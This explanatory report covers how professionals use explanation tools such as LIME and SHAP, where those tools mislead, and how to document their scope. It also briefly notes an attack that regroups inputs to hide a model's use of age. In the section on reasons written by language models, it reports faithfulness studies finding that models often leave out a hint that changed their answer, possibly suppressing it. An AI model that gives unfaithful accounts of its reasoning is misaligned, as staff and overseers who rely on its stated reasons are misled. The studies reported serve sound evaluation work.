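# How professionals use explainable AI tools at work, and how that differs from what the tools were designed for

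## What explanation tools are and whom they were built for

An explanation tool is software that gives reasons for a machine-learning model's output or shows what that output depends on. Researchers developed such tools because the most accurate models had become too complex for even specialists to understand. People at work often use the results in ways the makers did not intend. In 2017, for example, the management of a large German bank handed loan decisions to a model. It produced a one-page list of reasons with each rejection so that loan consultants could explain the decision to the customer. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *Let Me Explain*, found that the consultants kept the page out of the customer's sight and gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold.

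### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input to a model, such as an applicant's income or a word in a document, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The two best-known tools are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, leaving out some words of a text or greying out some patches of a picture, and collects the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The resulting explanation is a short list of inputs with their weights, which show how much each input counts for or against the prediction.

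*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a tool that takes a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players and applies it to a model's inputs. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which is what one would expect without knowing anything about the case, and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the inputs. The effect of learning one input can depend on which others are already known, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the inputs could be learned.

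A saliency map, or heatmap, is the equivalent for pictures and marks the regions that most influenced the model's output. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that an image model had labelled electric, LIME highlighted the fretboard.

Counterfactual explanations state which changes to the inputs would have produced a different output, for example that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant had missed two fewer payments. An interpretable model needs no separate tool because a person can read it directly, as with a linear model in which every input has a visible weight. Lundberg and Lee held that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and offered SHAP for models too complex to be their own explanation.

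A newer kind of explanation is prose written by a language model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes two forms: turning the technical output of an explanation tool into readable reasons, and explaining the subject matter independently of any model's decision. The readable reasons are faithful only if they match what the model's output depended on. Faithfulness doesn't apply to an explanation of the subject matter, because it isn't about a particular output, and a reader would be mistaken to take it as the reason for a decision.

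*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) sorts explanation methods by the user questions they can answer. Feature attribution mainly explains why the model made a particular prediction. A counterfactual can also show what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Someone who has just been refused a loan probably cares more about what would have to change, so anyone choosing a kind of explanation is also choosing which users to serve, whether or not they notice.

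### What the makers of LIME and SHAP had in mind

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote about two decisions that depend on trust. The first is whether to act on a single prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to decide whether to believe the prediction. The second decision is whether to deploy a model, and the user is a practitioner choosing between models whose accuracy figures may be misleading.

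They used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist to show how badly such figures can mislead. It scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from the same collection, partly by relying on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". It scored only 57.3 per cent on web pages about religion and atheism. A second version, trained on cleaned data, did worse on the posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning, who each saw explanations for six documents, were mostly able to pick the version that would do better in the real world.

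In another test, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course examined a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Ten students trusted it before they saw explanations, and three trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

These experiments give much stronger support for using LIME to judge a model than for using it to judge a single prediction. For single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues relied on simulated users, and no doctors treating patients took part. Liao and colleagues later questioned whether a list of contributing symptoms would meet a doctor's needs.

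Lundberg and Lee wrote less about purpose. They said that correctly interpreting a model's output creates appropriate trust in users, suggests how to improve the model and helps people understand the process being modelled, but they did not say who the users were. In their tests, crowd workers divided the credit for a simple outcome, such as a sickness score that depended on fever and cough, and SHAP's division matched theirs more closely than those of rival methods did. This is some evidence that SHAP's numbers look reasonable to people, but the tests did not measure whether the numbers help anyone make better decisions.

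Researchers still often have a doctor in mind as the user, as in the flu example. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that 50 of 82 papers covered using explanations to support decisions, while only three covered using them to improve the model. A review of user-centred studies will include few engineers, but the figures still show that designers of medical explanations mainly wanted to help doctors make decisions.

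### Who received the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied what organisations were doing with these tools. They believed it was the first study of its kind. They interviewed two groups of people, about fifty in total, from about thirty organisations.

The first group was about twenty data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped the tools would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and notice when the data drifted after release. They also wanted to get models through internal audit and to give reasons to customers and regulators.

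About thirty people made up the second group, which supplied most of the findings. They came from some twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that formulates good practice for AI. Around a third were executives and around half were research scientists or engineers; the rest were professors who had advised companies. From these interviews Bhatt and colleagues listed eight deployments:

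| Field | What the model did | Kind of explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Machine-learning engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Machine-learning engineers |
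| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Machine-learning engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Smallest change that defeats the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers received the explanations in five of the eight listed cases. The list is a selection, and members of the Partnership on AI had presumably thought harder about explanation than most firms, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate for industry. But in the interviews too, the people who looked at explanations were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists. They used them mainly as a sanity check, to see whether a model relied on plausible inputs. One company that analysed video of drivers' faces expected its smile detector to depend on the mouth, and it did. Its detector for raised cheeks turned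 out to depend on the mouth as well, because people who smile also raise their cheeks.

Several obstacles kept explanations from being used more widely. Organisations still judged explanations against the views of domain experts, and the two often disagreed, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. Some explanations took too long to compute, including one that an insurer wanted to use to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. That calculation also tended to return the same outliers for every driver. Counterfactuals could describe changes that were impossible in real life, and explanations could leak information about the model or its training data. Bhatt and colleagues thought the underlying problem was that organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. One researcher recalled that senior managers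 had pushed for explainability, and that it sometimes became a formality.

Several groups of people could also use the same explanation. A company that served financial institutions generated SHAP-style attributions for credit models. Risk analysts reviewed them before launch to see whether the model used the inputs a human would, and loan officers had access to them afterwards. Customer support staff could use the same percentages to tell people what had gone into a decision, although the company did not yet show customers the explanations as the reasoning behind the model's output.

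Bhatt and colleagues concluded that practice fell short of the goal of transparency because explanations seldom reached end users. However, they use "end user" inconsistently. In one place it means anyone who makes a decision based on the model's output, which would include the loan officers in the table, and elsewhere it means the person the decision affects. The finding is much stronger for loan applicants than for loan officers. Applicants have since received more attention. For example, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, ran an online experiment on whether different kinds of explanation help consumers spot errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions.

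### Whose intention, and which users

The engineers' sanity check was an ordinary use of the tools as the LIME paper described them. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed exactly this kind of inspection before a model goes into service. But the check departed from the goal of transparency. The European Union's data protection law entitles people subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved, and technology companies had written transparency into their published principles.

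Both answers are right, and they differ because they refer to different people's intentions. Intended use is the purpose, user and situation for which the designers built an explanation tool, but "designers" may mean the inventors of a method, the team that built it into a company's software or the managers who ordered it. Their plans also change, so anyone describing an intended use has to specify whose intention it was, and when. At the German bank, the relevant intention was management's when it introduced the model. Management meant the page of reasons to help consultants understand a rejection and explain it. Actual use is what people at work do with the explanation, including ignoring or withholding it.

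The users fall into three groups with different needs. Data scientists, including machine-learning engineers, build models and check them. Frontline specialists, such as nurses and police analysts, use a model's output to decide about a case. The third group is staff who must justify a decision to someone else, often one they did not make. *Toward Best Practices for Explainable B2B Machine Learning* (Kuksenok, 2019) describes this third group from experience at a maker of recruitment chatbots. Project managers there were the primary audience for information about the model, and the clients they had to explain its behaviour to were a secondary audience. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise treats explanation as work that colleagues do together, after which a person passes the result on to those affected.

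A job title doesn't determine which group of users someone belongs to. The German loan consultants used to decide on loans and explain their decisions, but after 2017 they only explained decisions.

### Repurposing and non-use

Repurposing means using an explanation for a purpose its designers did not plan. Researchers studied the same behaviour with other workplace technology long before explanation tools became common. *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use* (DeSanctis and Poole, 1994) distinguished the structures that a technology provides from those that emerge as people use it. *Technologies-in-Practice* (Orlikowski, 1999) gave the example of the fax machine, which its developers in the 1950s had meant for broadcasting. *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* (Dourish) used "appropriation" for the whole process of adopting a technology, adapting it and fitting it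 into one's work, sometimes for ends beyond the original design. "Workaround" is a narrower term, which *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defined as a change people make to a way of working to get past an obstacle. For instance, call-centre staff in insurance typed dummy data into compulsory fields so that the system would give them a quote. Alter allowed that workarounds may be entirely ethical, questionable or fraudulent. *Technological appropriations as workarounds* (Barrett, 2018) explored the good outcomes that can follow when staff use electronic health records in ways that differ from the design.

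So a departure from the design is not in itself a fault. Whether repurposing an explanation is sound depends on whether the conclusion someone draws lies within its scope, the set of conclusions that its method of calculation can support. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (Benk, Weibel and Ferrario, 2022) describes data scientists at a Swiss insurer who ran SHAP on a complex model to find ideas for improving a simpler one, which looks sound so long as they test the improved model on data. Treating a feature attribution as advice on what to change is unsound, because a feature's share of the credit for one output does not show what a different input would have produced. Readers easily make this kind of mistake. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers showed people three explanations of an AI score for an applicant called Alex, one at a time, and studied the misunderstandings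 that arose. One question was what Alex could change to get a score of 50. The three explanations together contained the answers to all the questions, but people first had to interpret each one alone.

Finally, non-use covers explanations that people ignore, avoid or withhold, and it can be reasonable. One consultant at the German bank described rejections of applicants with above-average incomes and no debts, for which the page of reasons said only "unstable financial situation", leaving little to pass on to the customer. But the consultants also feared that customers would see them as redundant, and even an excellent page would not have removed that motive for withholding it. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* describes a less innocent kind of non-use, in an experiment where participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the model penalised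 non-white or female borrowers. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the model's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these looked purely financial or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics.

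## Recording what an explanation can and cannot show

Professionals rarely know the scope of the explanations they use, so the first task in investigating unplanned uses is to write a short statement of scope for each explanation on screen. The statement gives the question the explanation answers, what it compares the case with, and which conclusions it does not support. Someone who knows the tool's settings has to help write the statement, because users never see most of those settings.

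### The comparison behind a SHAP value

SHAP's scope follows from the Shapley formula. For a model with M inputs, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, give the value of input j as

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs treated as known, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when input j is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The sum runs over every S that does not include j.

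In this hypothetical example, an insurer's model gives a claim a 60 per cent chance of needing specialist review, based on the claim amount and the number of prior claims. Two inputs can come in only two orders, so the value assigned to each is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The table gives the model's average output for each set of known inputs, calculated against two groups of claims.

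| Known inputs | Against all claims | Against high-value claims only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 45% |
| Claim amount alone | 35% | 48% |
| Prior claims alone | 30% | 57% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| **Value for claim amount** | **22.5 points** | **3 points** |
| **Value for prior claims** | **17.5 points** | **12 points** |

With all claims as the baseline, introducing the amount first raises the output by 15 points, from 20 to 35. Introducing it second raises the output by 30, from 30 to 60, so its average contribution is 22.5 points. Prior claims add 10 points when introduced first and 25 when introduced second, for an average of 17.5. With high-value claims as the baseline, the amount adds 3 points in either order and prior claims add 12.

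The model and the claim are the same in both columns, but the top reason differs because a large amount is unusual among all claims and ordinary among high-value ones. Both columns also pass the usual arithmetic check, that the starting average plus the values equals the output (20 + 22.5 + 17.5 and 45 + 3 + 12 both make 60), so the check cannot show which comparison group is right. That depends on the question. A handler who deals with every kind of claim probably wants to know why this one stands out from the rest. A handler on a high-value team would get a more useful answer from the second column.

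*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the reference data as part of what SHAP measures, because drawing a fresh sample of them can change the explanation even when the case and the model stay the same. The effect is not always large. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training data and the full dataset hardly matters when the two have similar distributions, and that the danger comes from reference data that are heavily skewed or have shifted away from the training data. Some designers deliberately choose a narrow reference group. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), for example, compared each unusual reading with similar readings. This is a sensible way to find out what is odd about a reading given its circumstances, but anyone who took the result as a comparison with average consumption would misread it.

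The record also needs to state the units of an explanation. The fraud-scoring system in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) reports its risk scores as probabilities, but its SHAP values are on the raw scale of XGBoost, a program that builds a model out of many small decision trees. For a yes-or-no prediction, that scale is normally the logarithm of the odds. A SHAP value of 1 would then raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a probability of 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. Anyone who reads SHAP values on this scale as percentage points will get the size of the effect wrong, even if the order of the reasons is right.

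### Recoded inputs and rival methods

The way an input is represented also affects how much importance an explanation tool assigns to it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) showed this with census data from Virginia and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important input when the tool received it as an exact number. When the researchers sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its band, age dropped to fifth place, although neither the model nor the SHAP explainer had changed. In other cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging white people with either Asian or Black people into one category could cut the importance of race almost to nothing.

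SHAP measures what a value adds relative to other people's values, so grouping ages into broad bands can make age look less important. An age of 30 may be rare among a lender's customers, but being under 50 is common, and swapping one common value for another changes little. Hwang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this to hide a model's use of age. An analyst who groups ages only to make a screen tidier could hide it by accident. Splitting a category into yes-or-no inputs causes a related problem, because a non-smoker may get credit once for being a non-smoker and again for not being a smoker. Hwang and colleagues add these contributions together to find the category's total effect.

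Two tools can also disagree when both apply the Shapley formula correctly. To find the average output when only the claim amount is given, a tool has to fill in the number of prior claims. Marginal SHAP draws that number from all the reference claims, while conditional SHAP draws it only from claims of a similar amount. If people who make large claims also tend to have more prior claims, conditional SHAP will give the claim amount some of the credit for prior claims. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form, but Jullum and colleagues point out that the calculation Lundberg and Lee proposed estimates the marginal form, and that almost all current software does the same.

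Researchers disagree about which form is better. Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional one, because the marginal one feeds the model combinations of inputs that rarely occur, where its output has little practical meaning. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that conditional SHAP can give large values to completely irrelevant inputs, so an engineer checking whether a model uses applicants' postcodes has good reason to avoid it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) finds fault with both forms. In its example of a model that predicts salaries, marginal SHAP ignores the effect of education on seniority, while conditional SHAP lets a degree alter the employee's age.

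LIME and SHAP answer different questions. LIME uses altered copies close to the case, while SHAP swaps in values from reference cases that may be far from it. When their top reasons differ, they can both be correct, but that is little help to a clinician looking at both.

### Reasons for an output and causes in the world

A feature attribution describes how a model reached an output, but does not show what causes the outcome it predicts. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates the difference with a made-up example in which a model predicts diabetes from only two inputs, a patient's blood glucose reading and carbohydrate intake. A doctor takes the reading to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise.

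A healthy patient who ate 110 units of carbohydrate would be expected to have a reading of 129 (85 + 44). A patient who ate 10 units would be expected to have a reading of only 89 without diabetes, and 129 with it. A reading of 129 therefore suggests good health after a large breakfast and diabetes after a small one. The model correctly takes carbohydrate intake into account, and SHAP correctly counts a high intake as evidence against diabetes. But someone who read that SHAP value as a causal claim would conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

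Statisticians call an input like carbohydrate intake a suppressor. It has no connection with diabetes in itself, and it helps the model only by accounting for part of another input. Martin and Haufe's revised method gives carbohydrate intake zero importance, which matches the medical facts, but the method needs a diagram of what causes what, and the data alone are generally not enough to produce one. The zero would also mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the model uses carbohydrate intake, because the model does use it.

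An attribution can also mislead about why a particular decision was made. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Her credit played no part in the decision because the bank never checked it, yet SHAP splits the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. If half the applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit, the average approval rate is 25 per cent. Learning either fact about Alice lowers her chance of approval to zero and leaves nothing for the other fact to explain, so each gets half of the 25 points. SHAP correctly reflects the bank's use of credit scores, although the bank uses them only for men. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a method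 that gets Alice's case right, but it requires a causal model of the whole decision process.

At most, the 17.5 points for prior claims give the insurer a question to investigate by other means. They do not show that past claims make a new one complicated, and they are not evidence of dishonesty.

### Advice on what to change

Suppose the claimant wants to know whether a smaller claim would have avoided the review. The 22.5 points for claim amount do not show this, because they come from a comparison with other people's claims. The model might even give a slightly smaller claim a higher score, for example if it had learned that people who exaggerate tend to stop just below a reporting threshold. The *Explanation Navigator* study of Alex's score found that readers easily mistake a factor's points for the effect of changing that factor.

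Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's value depends only on its own effect. A user might apply some rule to these values to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The rule has one success rate for models where the output would rise and another for models where it would fall. For a reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, the two worst-case rates never add up to more than 100 per cent, which the user could match by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin.

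The proof relies on reference cases that may be far from the case being explained. One can keep the model's behaviour near that case fixed and change it further away until the input's attribution equals any chosen number. Two models can therefore have the same attribution for an input but respond in opposite ways when that input changes. This means one cannot infer that increasing an input with a positive attribution would increase the output, or that changing an input with an attribution of zero would have no effect.

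Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether their worst-case results applied to the kinds of models people train in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect on the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, LIME and methods based on the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the case being explained) sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases, and nobody could have known in advance which ones.

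Despite these results, attributions in a linear model do recover how the output responds to each input, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Marginal SHAP also guarantees a value of zero for any input that never affects the output, so a correctly calculated nonzero value shows that the model uses the input somewhere. In their sanity check, the engineers can therefore treat a large value for an implausible input as a warning, but they cannot conclude from a value near zero that the model ignores the input.

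The best option, for anyone with access to the model, is to test it directly. The insurer can keep the number of prior claims fixed, run the model with a range of claim amounts and record the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this simple approach can outperform many elaborate attribution methods once the user has specified exactly what they want to know. The result still describes only the model, so a claim with a lower score may be just as hard to handle.

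### Claims about the whole model

A SHAP value explains one output. To describe a whole model, analysts usually average the size of each input's SHAP values over many cases. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) note that this practice is widespread although no method existed for calculating confidence intervals for these averages, and they provide one. Without such intervals, readers can't tell whether a small gap between the first and second bars of an importance chart is due to chance.

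Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the output alone would allow. SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a complex enough tree can match the explanation exactly and still predict anything on other cases. Collecting more explanations never helps, because a tree can match all of those too. If the depth of the trees is limited, however, SHAP does become informative.

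This standard is strict, since it concerns what a reader can rule out with certainty when they know only the type of model. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to later research. In practice every company's model has some limit on its depth, but that may not help the reader much, because a model that adds up 100 trees of six levels each is equivalent to a single tree of up to 600 levels. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. For high-stakes decisions they recommend giving the reader additional information, such as how simple the model is. With generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, designers could do better by showing the whole curve instead of the marginal SHAP value, which is just the curve's height at the person's value minus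 its average height.

Retraining a model can also change how an explanation ranks its inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on one or the other. A ranking that puts one input above the other must then either change from model to model or be wrong about some of them. Reporting the two inputs as tied avoids this problem.

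Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In data on cell nuclei from breast tumours, two measures of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2 per cent, because one of them clearly mattered more. Part of the instability came from using different test cases for each model, and keeping them fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs in the tumour data from 37 to 23 per cent.

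This matters most when someone has to name a main reason. Income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated in lending data, so a lender might tell a rejected applicant that their income was too low and then, after retraining the model, that their debts were too high. Each explanation could be right about the model in use at the time, but neither supports a general claim that income matters more than debt. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and grouping any inputs that still can't be separated when reporting the results. Even with this averaging, the two measures of nucleus size swapped ranks about 30 per cent of the time.

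### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

In the same constructed example, the insurer sends every claim that scores above 50 per cent to a specialist. A counterfactual tool reports that this claim would have scored below 50 per cent if the claimant had made one prior claim instead of three. The tool has compared the claim with only one altered copy of it.

It does not follow that a claimant with no prior claims would also have avoided the review. Günther and colleagues distinguish weak counterfactuals, which are any altered copies with a different result, from strong ones, which are the closest such copies. A strong counterfactual also shows that no smaller change would have made a difference. A weak one gives the result at only one point, and a complex model may return to its original answer a very short distance away. Practical tools search for a nearby copy without guaranteeing that it is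 the nearest, so the scope statement should treat their results as weak unless the supplier can show otherwise. Even with a guarantee, which copy is nearest depends on how many pounds the tool counts as equal to one prior claim.

Counterfactuals that change only one thing can miss a cause. Suppose a bank rejects women without checking their credit scores and rejects men with bad credit. If Alice is a woman with bad credit, the bank would still reject her if she were a man or if her credit were good. Only changing both would reverse the decision. A counterfactual also describes an edit to a record. It does not show that a person could make the change, or that making it would alter anything in the world apart from the score.

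Depending on the method, a saliency map compares a picture with an all-black image, slightly altered copies, or versions with some regions blocked out. A reader will probably assume that the model needed the bright regions and ignored the dark ones. In image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, which used digits, clothing and small photographs, all the methods were close to random guessing at predicting whether changing a pixel would affect the output. The test was hard because it changed one pixel at a time, while people look at regions, so it does not show that every reading of a heatmap is worthless. It does mean that a dark patch over the watermark on an X-ray is poor evidence that the model ignores the watermark.

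The better test is to alter the watermark and run the model again. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on those pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs is feasible as a check before a model goes into service, but hardly for each patient.

### Reasons written by language models

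When a language model puts another tool's numbers into words, the prose can support only what those numbers support. A reviewer can check each sentence against the numbers, and should also look for what the prose leaves out, which will often be the reference group. Checking is harder when the language model assesses the claim itself and then gives its reasons, because there are no separate numbers to check against.

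Researchers test whether such reasons are faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. They look only at cases where the hint changed the answer, because a faithful account of the reasoning would then mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the main results of a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful accounts were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

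Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The models' overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5 per cent of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

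For people at work, the most important of Young's figures may be the difference between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Staff usually see only the answer, so the text they read often omits something that changed the result. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave most things out. A keyword search cannot show which explanation is right.

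All these rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also use exam questions with artificial hints rather than insurance files, and companies have since released newer models. The rates are therefore not error rates for any particular workplace, but they are a good reason to run a similar test there. The insurer could take a sample of old claims, add a note to each saying that a colleague already considers it suspicious, and count how often the note changes the assessment without appearing in the stated reasons.

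Until someone has done this, the scope statement should describe the reasons as points to verify. If the model writes that two repair invoices have the same number, a handler can check the file. The matching numbers may well justify a review, whether or not the model's assessment depended on them.

### A completed scope statement

The statement below is for the constructed example and would appear on a screen used by handlers who deal with all kinds of claims. It assumes the insurer uses marginal SHAP and has not yet compared retrained models.

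| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The model's estimate that this claim has a 60% chance of needing specialist review. |
| Question answered | How far did the claim amount and the number of prior claims each move the estimate away from the average for all claims? |
| Comparison | All claims received in the past 12 months, for which the average estimate is 20%. |
| Result | Claim amount: +22.5 points. Prior claims: +17.5 points. |
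| Effect of another comparison | Against high-value claims only, prior claims come first (12 points) and the amount second (3 points). |
| Method and units | Marginal SHAP, in percentage points of probability. |
| Form of the inputs | Exact amount in pounds; prior claims as a whole number. Grouping either into bands could change the values. |
| Conclusions supported | The model uses both inputs. Compared with all claims, the amount contributed more to this estimate than prior claims did. |
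| Conclusions not supported | That the estimate is correct. That a large amount or a history of claims causes complications or indicates fraud. That a smaller claim would have scored lower. That the amount is the most important input for claims in general. |
| How to answer other questions | For the effect of a change, run the model again with different amounts. For the whole model, average over many claims and report confidence intervals. For causes, investigate the claims themselves. |
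| Stability | Untested. If the two inputs are strongly correlated, treat their order as provisional until the data science team has compared retrained models. |
| When to revise | Whenever the model, the comparison group or the form of the inputs changes. |

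## Finding out how explanations are used in daily work

A scope statement sets out the conclusions an explanation can support, but not the ones people draw from it at work. To find those out, an investigator needs to know who looked at the explanation, what they wanted to know and what they did next. Some methods are good for finding out what people did and others for finding out what they wanted to know, so most investigations need at least two methods.

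### Asking people

Interviews are an inexpensive way to start, and often the only way to learn about uses that leave no record. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five teachers to talk through a decision, such as choosing a drug dose, with a mock-up of an AI system. They sorted what the participants said they would do into 60 types of action. They counted 2,190 mental actions, such as comparing the output with what one already knows, 200 actions within the software, and 270 elsewhere, such as phoning a pharmacist. Mental actions are probably overrepresented, because people thinking aloud about a mock-up that doesn't respond to clicks will mention a lot of thoughts. But even if there were far fewer of them, a record of clicks would miss most of what people do with an explanation.

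The main weakness of interviews is that people describe what they believe they do. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. All of them said they looked at the top five to eight inputs for each prediction that interested them, and 21 said they also checked whether certain inputs counted for or against it. These answers help a designer decide how many inputs to display. But only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the workings of any other method. An investigator therefore can't rely on interviewees to judge whether their conclusions fall within an explanation's scope, and has to compare their answers with the scope statement.

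When people describe what they might do rather than what they have done, it is a sign that an interview is going wrong. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 clinicians who worked with CONCERN, a hospital system that marks each patient green, yellow or red according to their risk of deteriorating. Clicking on the colour opens a screen showing the five groups of factors behind the score. One physician said that a change to yellow might be a good time to look at what had contributed to it, and added, "I think there's a way to review" that. Someone who often opened the screen would presumably have known there was. A nurse said they could cite a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. No log would record that use, but the nurse was also describing something that might happen.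 Interviewers are likely to learn more about what people do by asking them to go through the last case they handled, with the file open.

Schwartz and colleagues let clinicians who had chosen not to use the system take part, so that they would not hear only from people who liked it. They stopped learning anything new at the 11th interview. That gives a rough idea of how many interviews a study of one tool needs, although 14 of the 17 clinicians came from the same hospital.

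People's opinions about which features are helpful don't reliably show how they use them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for judging whether a job-matching model treated groups fairly. Seven people called its diagram of how attributes relate to each other the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for the task it was built for. It is also safer for interviewers to point to the explanation panel than to ask whether people use "the explanation", because some people may answer about the whole system. The doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the screen.

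### Watching people work

In a contextual inquiry, the investigator watches someone do their ordinary work and asks about it as they go. This reveals habits that people don't think worth mentioning. However, a session covers only a few cases and will probably miss rare events such as a customer's complaint. People also behave differently when someone is watching. If staff open the explanation in every case during the visit, but in only one case out of ten on other days according to the log, they were mostly being polite to the investigator.

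Having people think aloud as they use a tool can expose misunderstandings that a log of what they viewed would miss. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten clinicians tried a system that predicts lung cancer relapse and explains each prediction by showing other patients whose data influenced it. Seven said the explanation confused or misled them when it appeared beside the score, and only three understood the approach.

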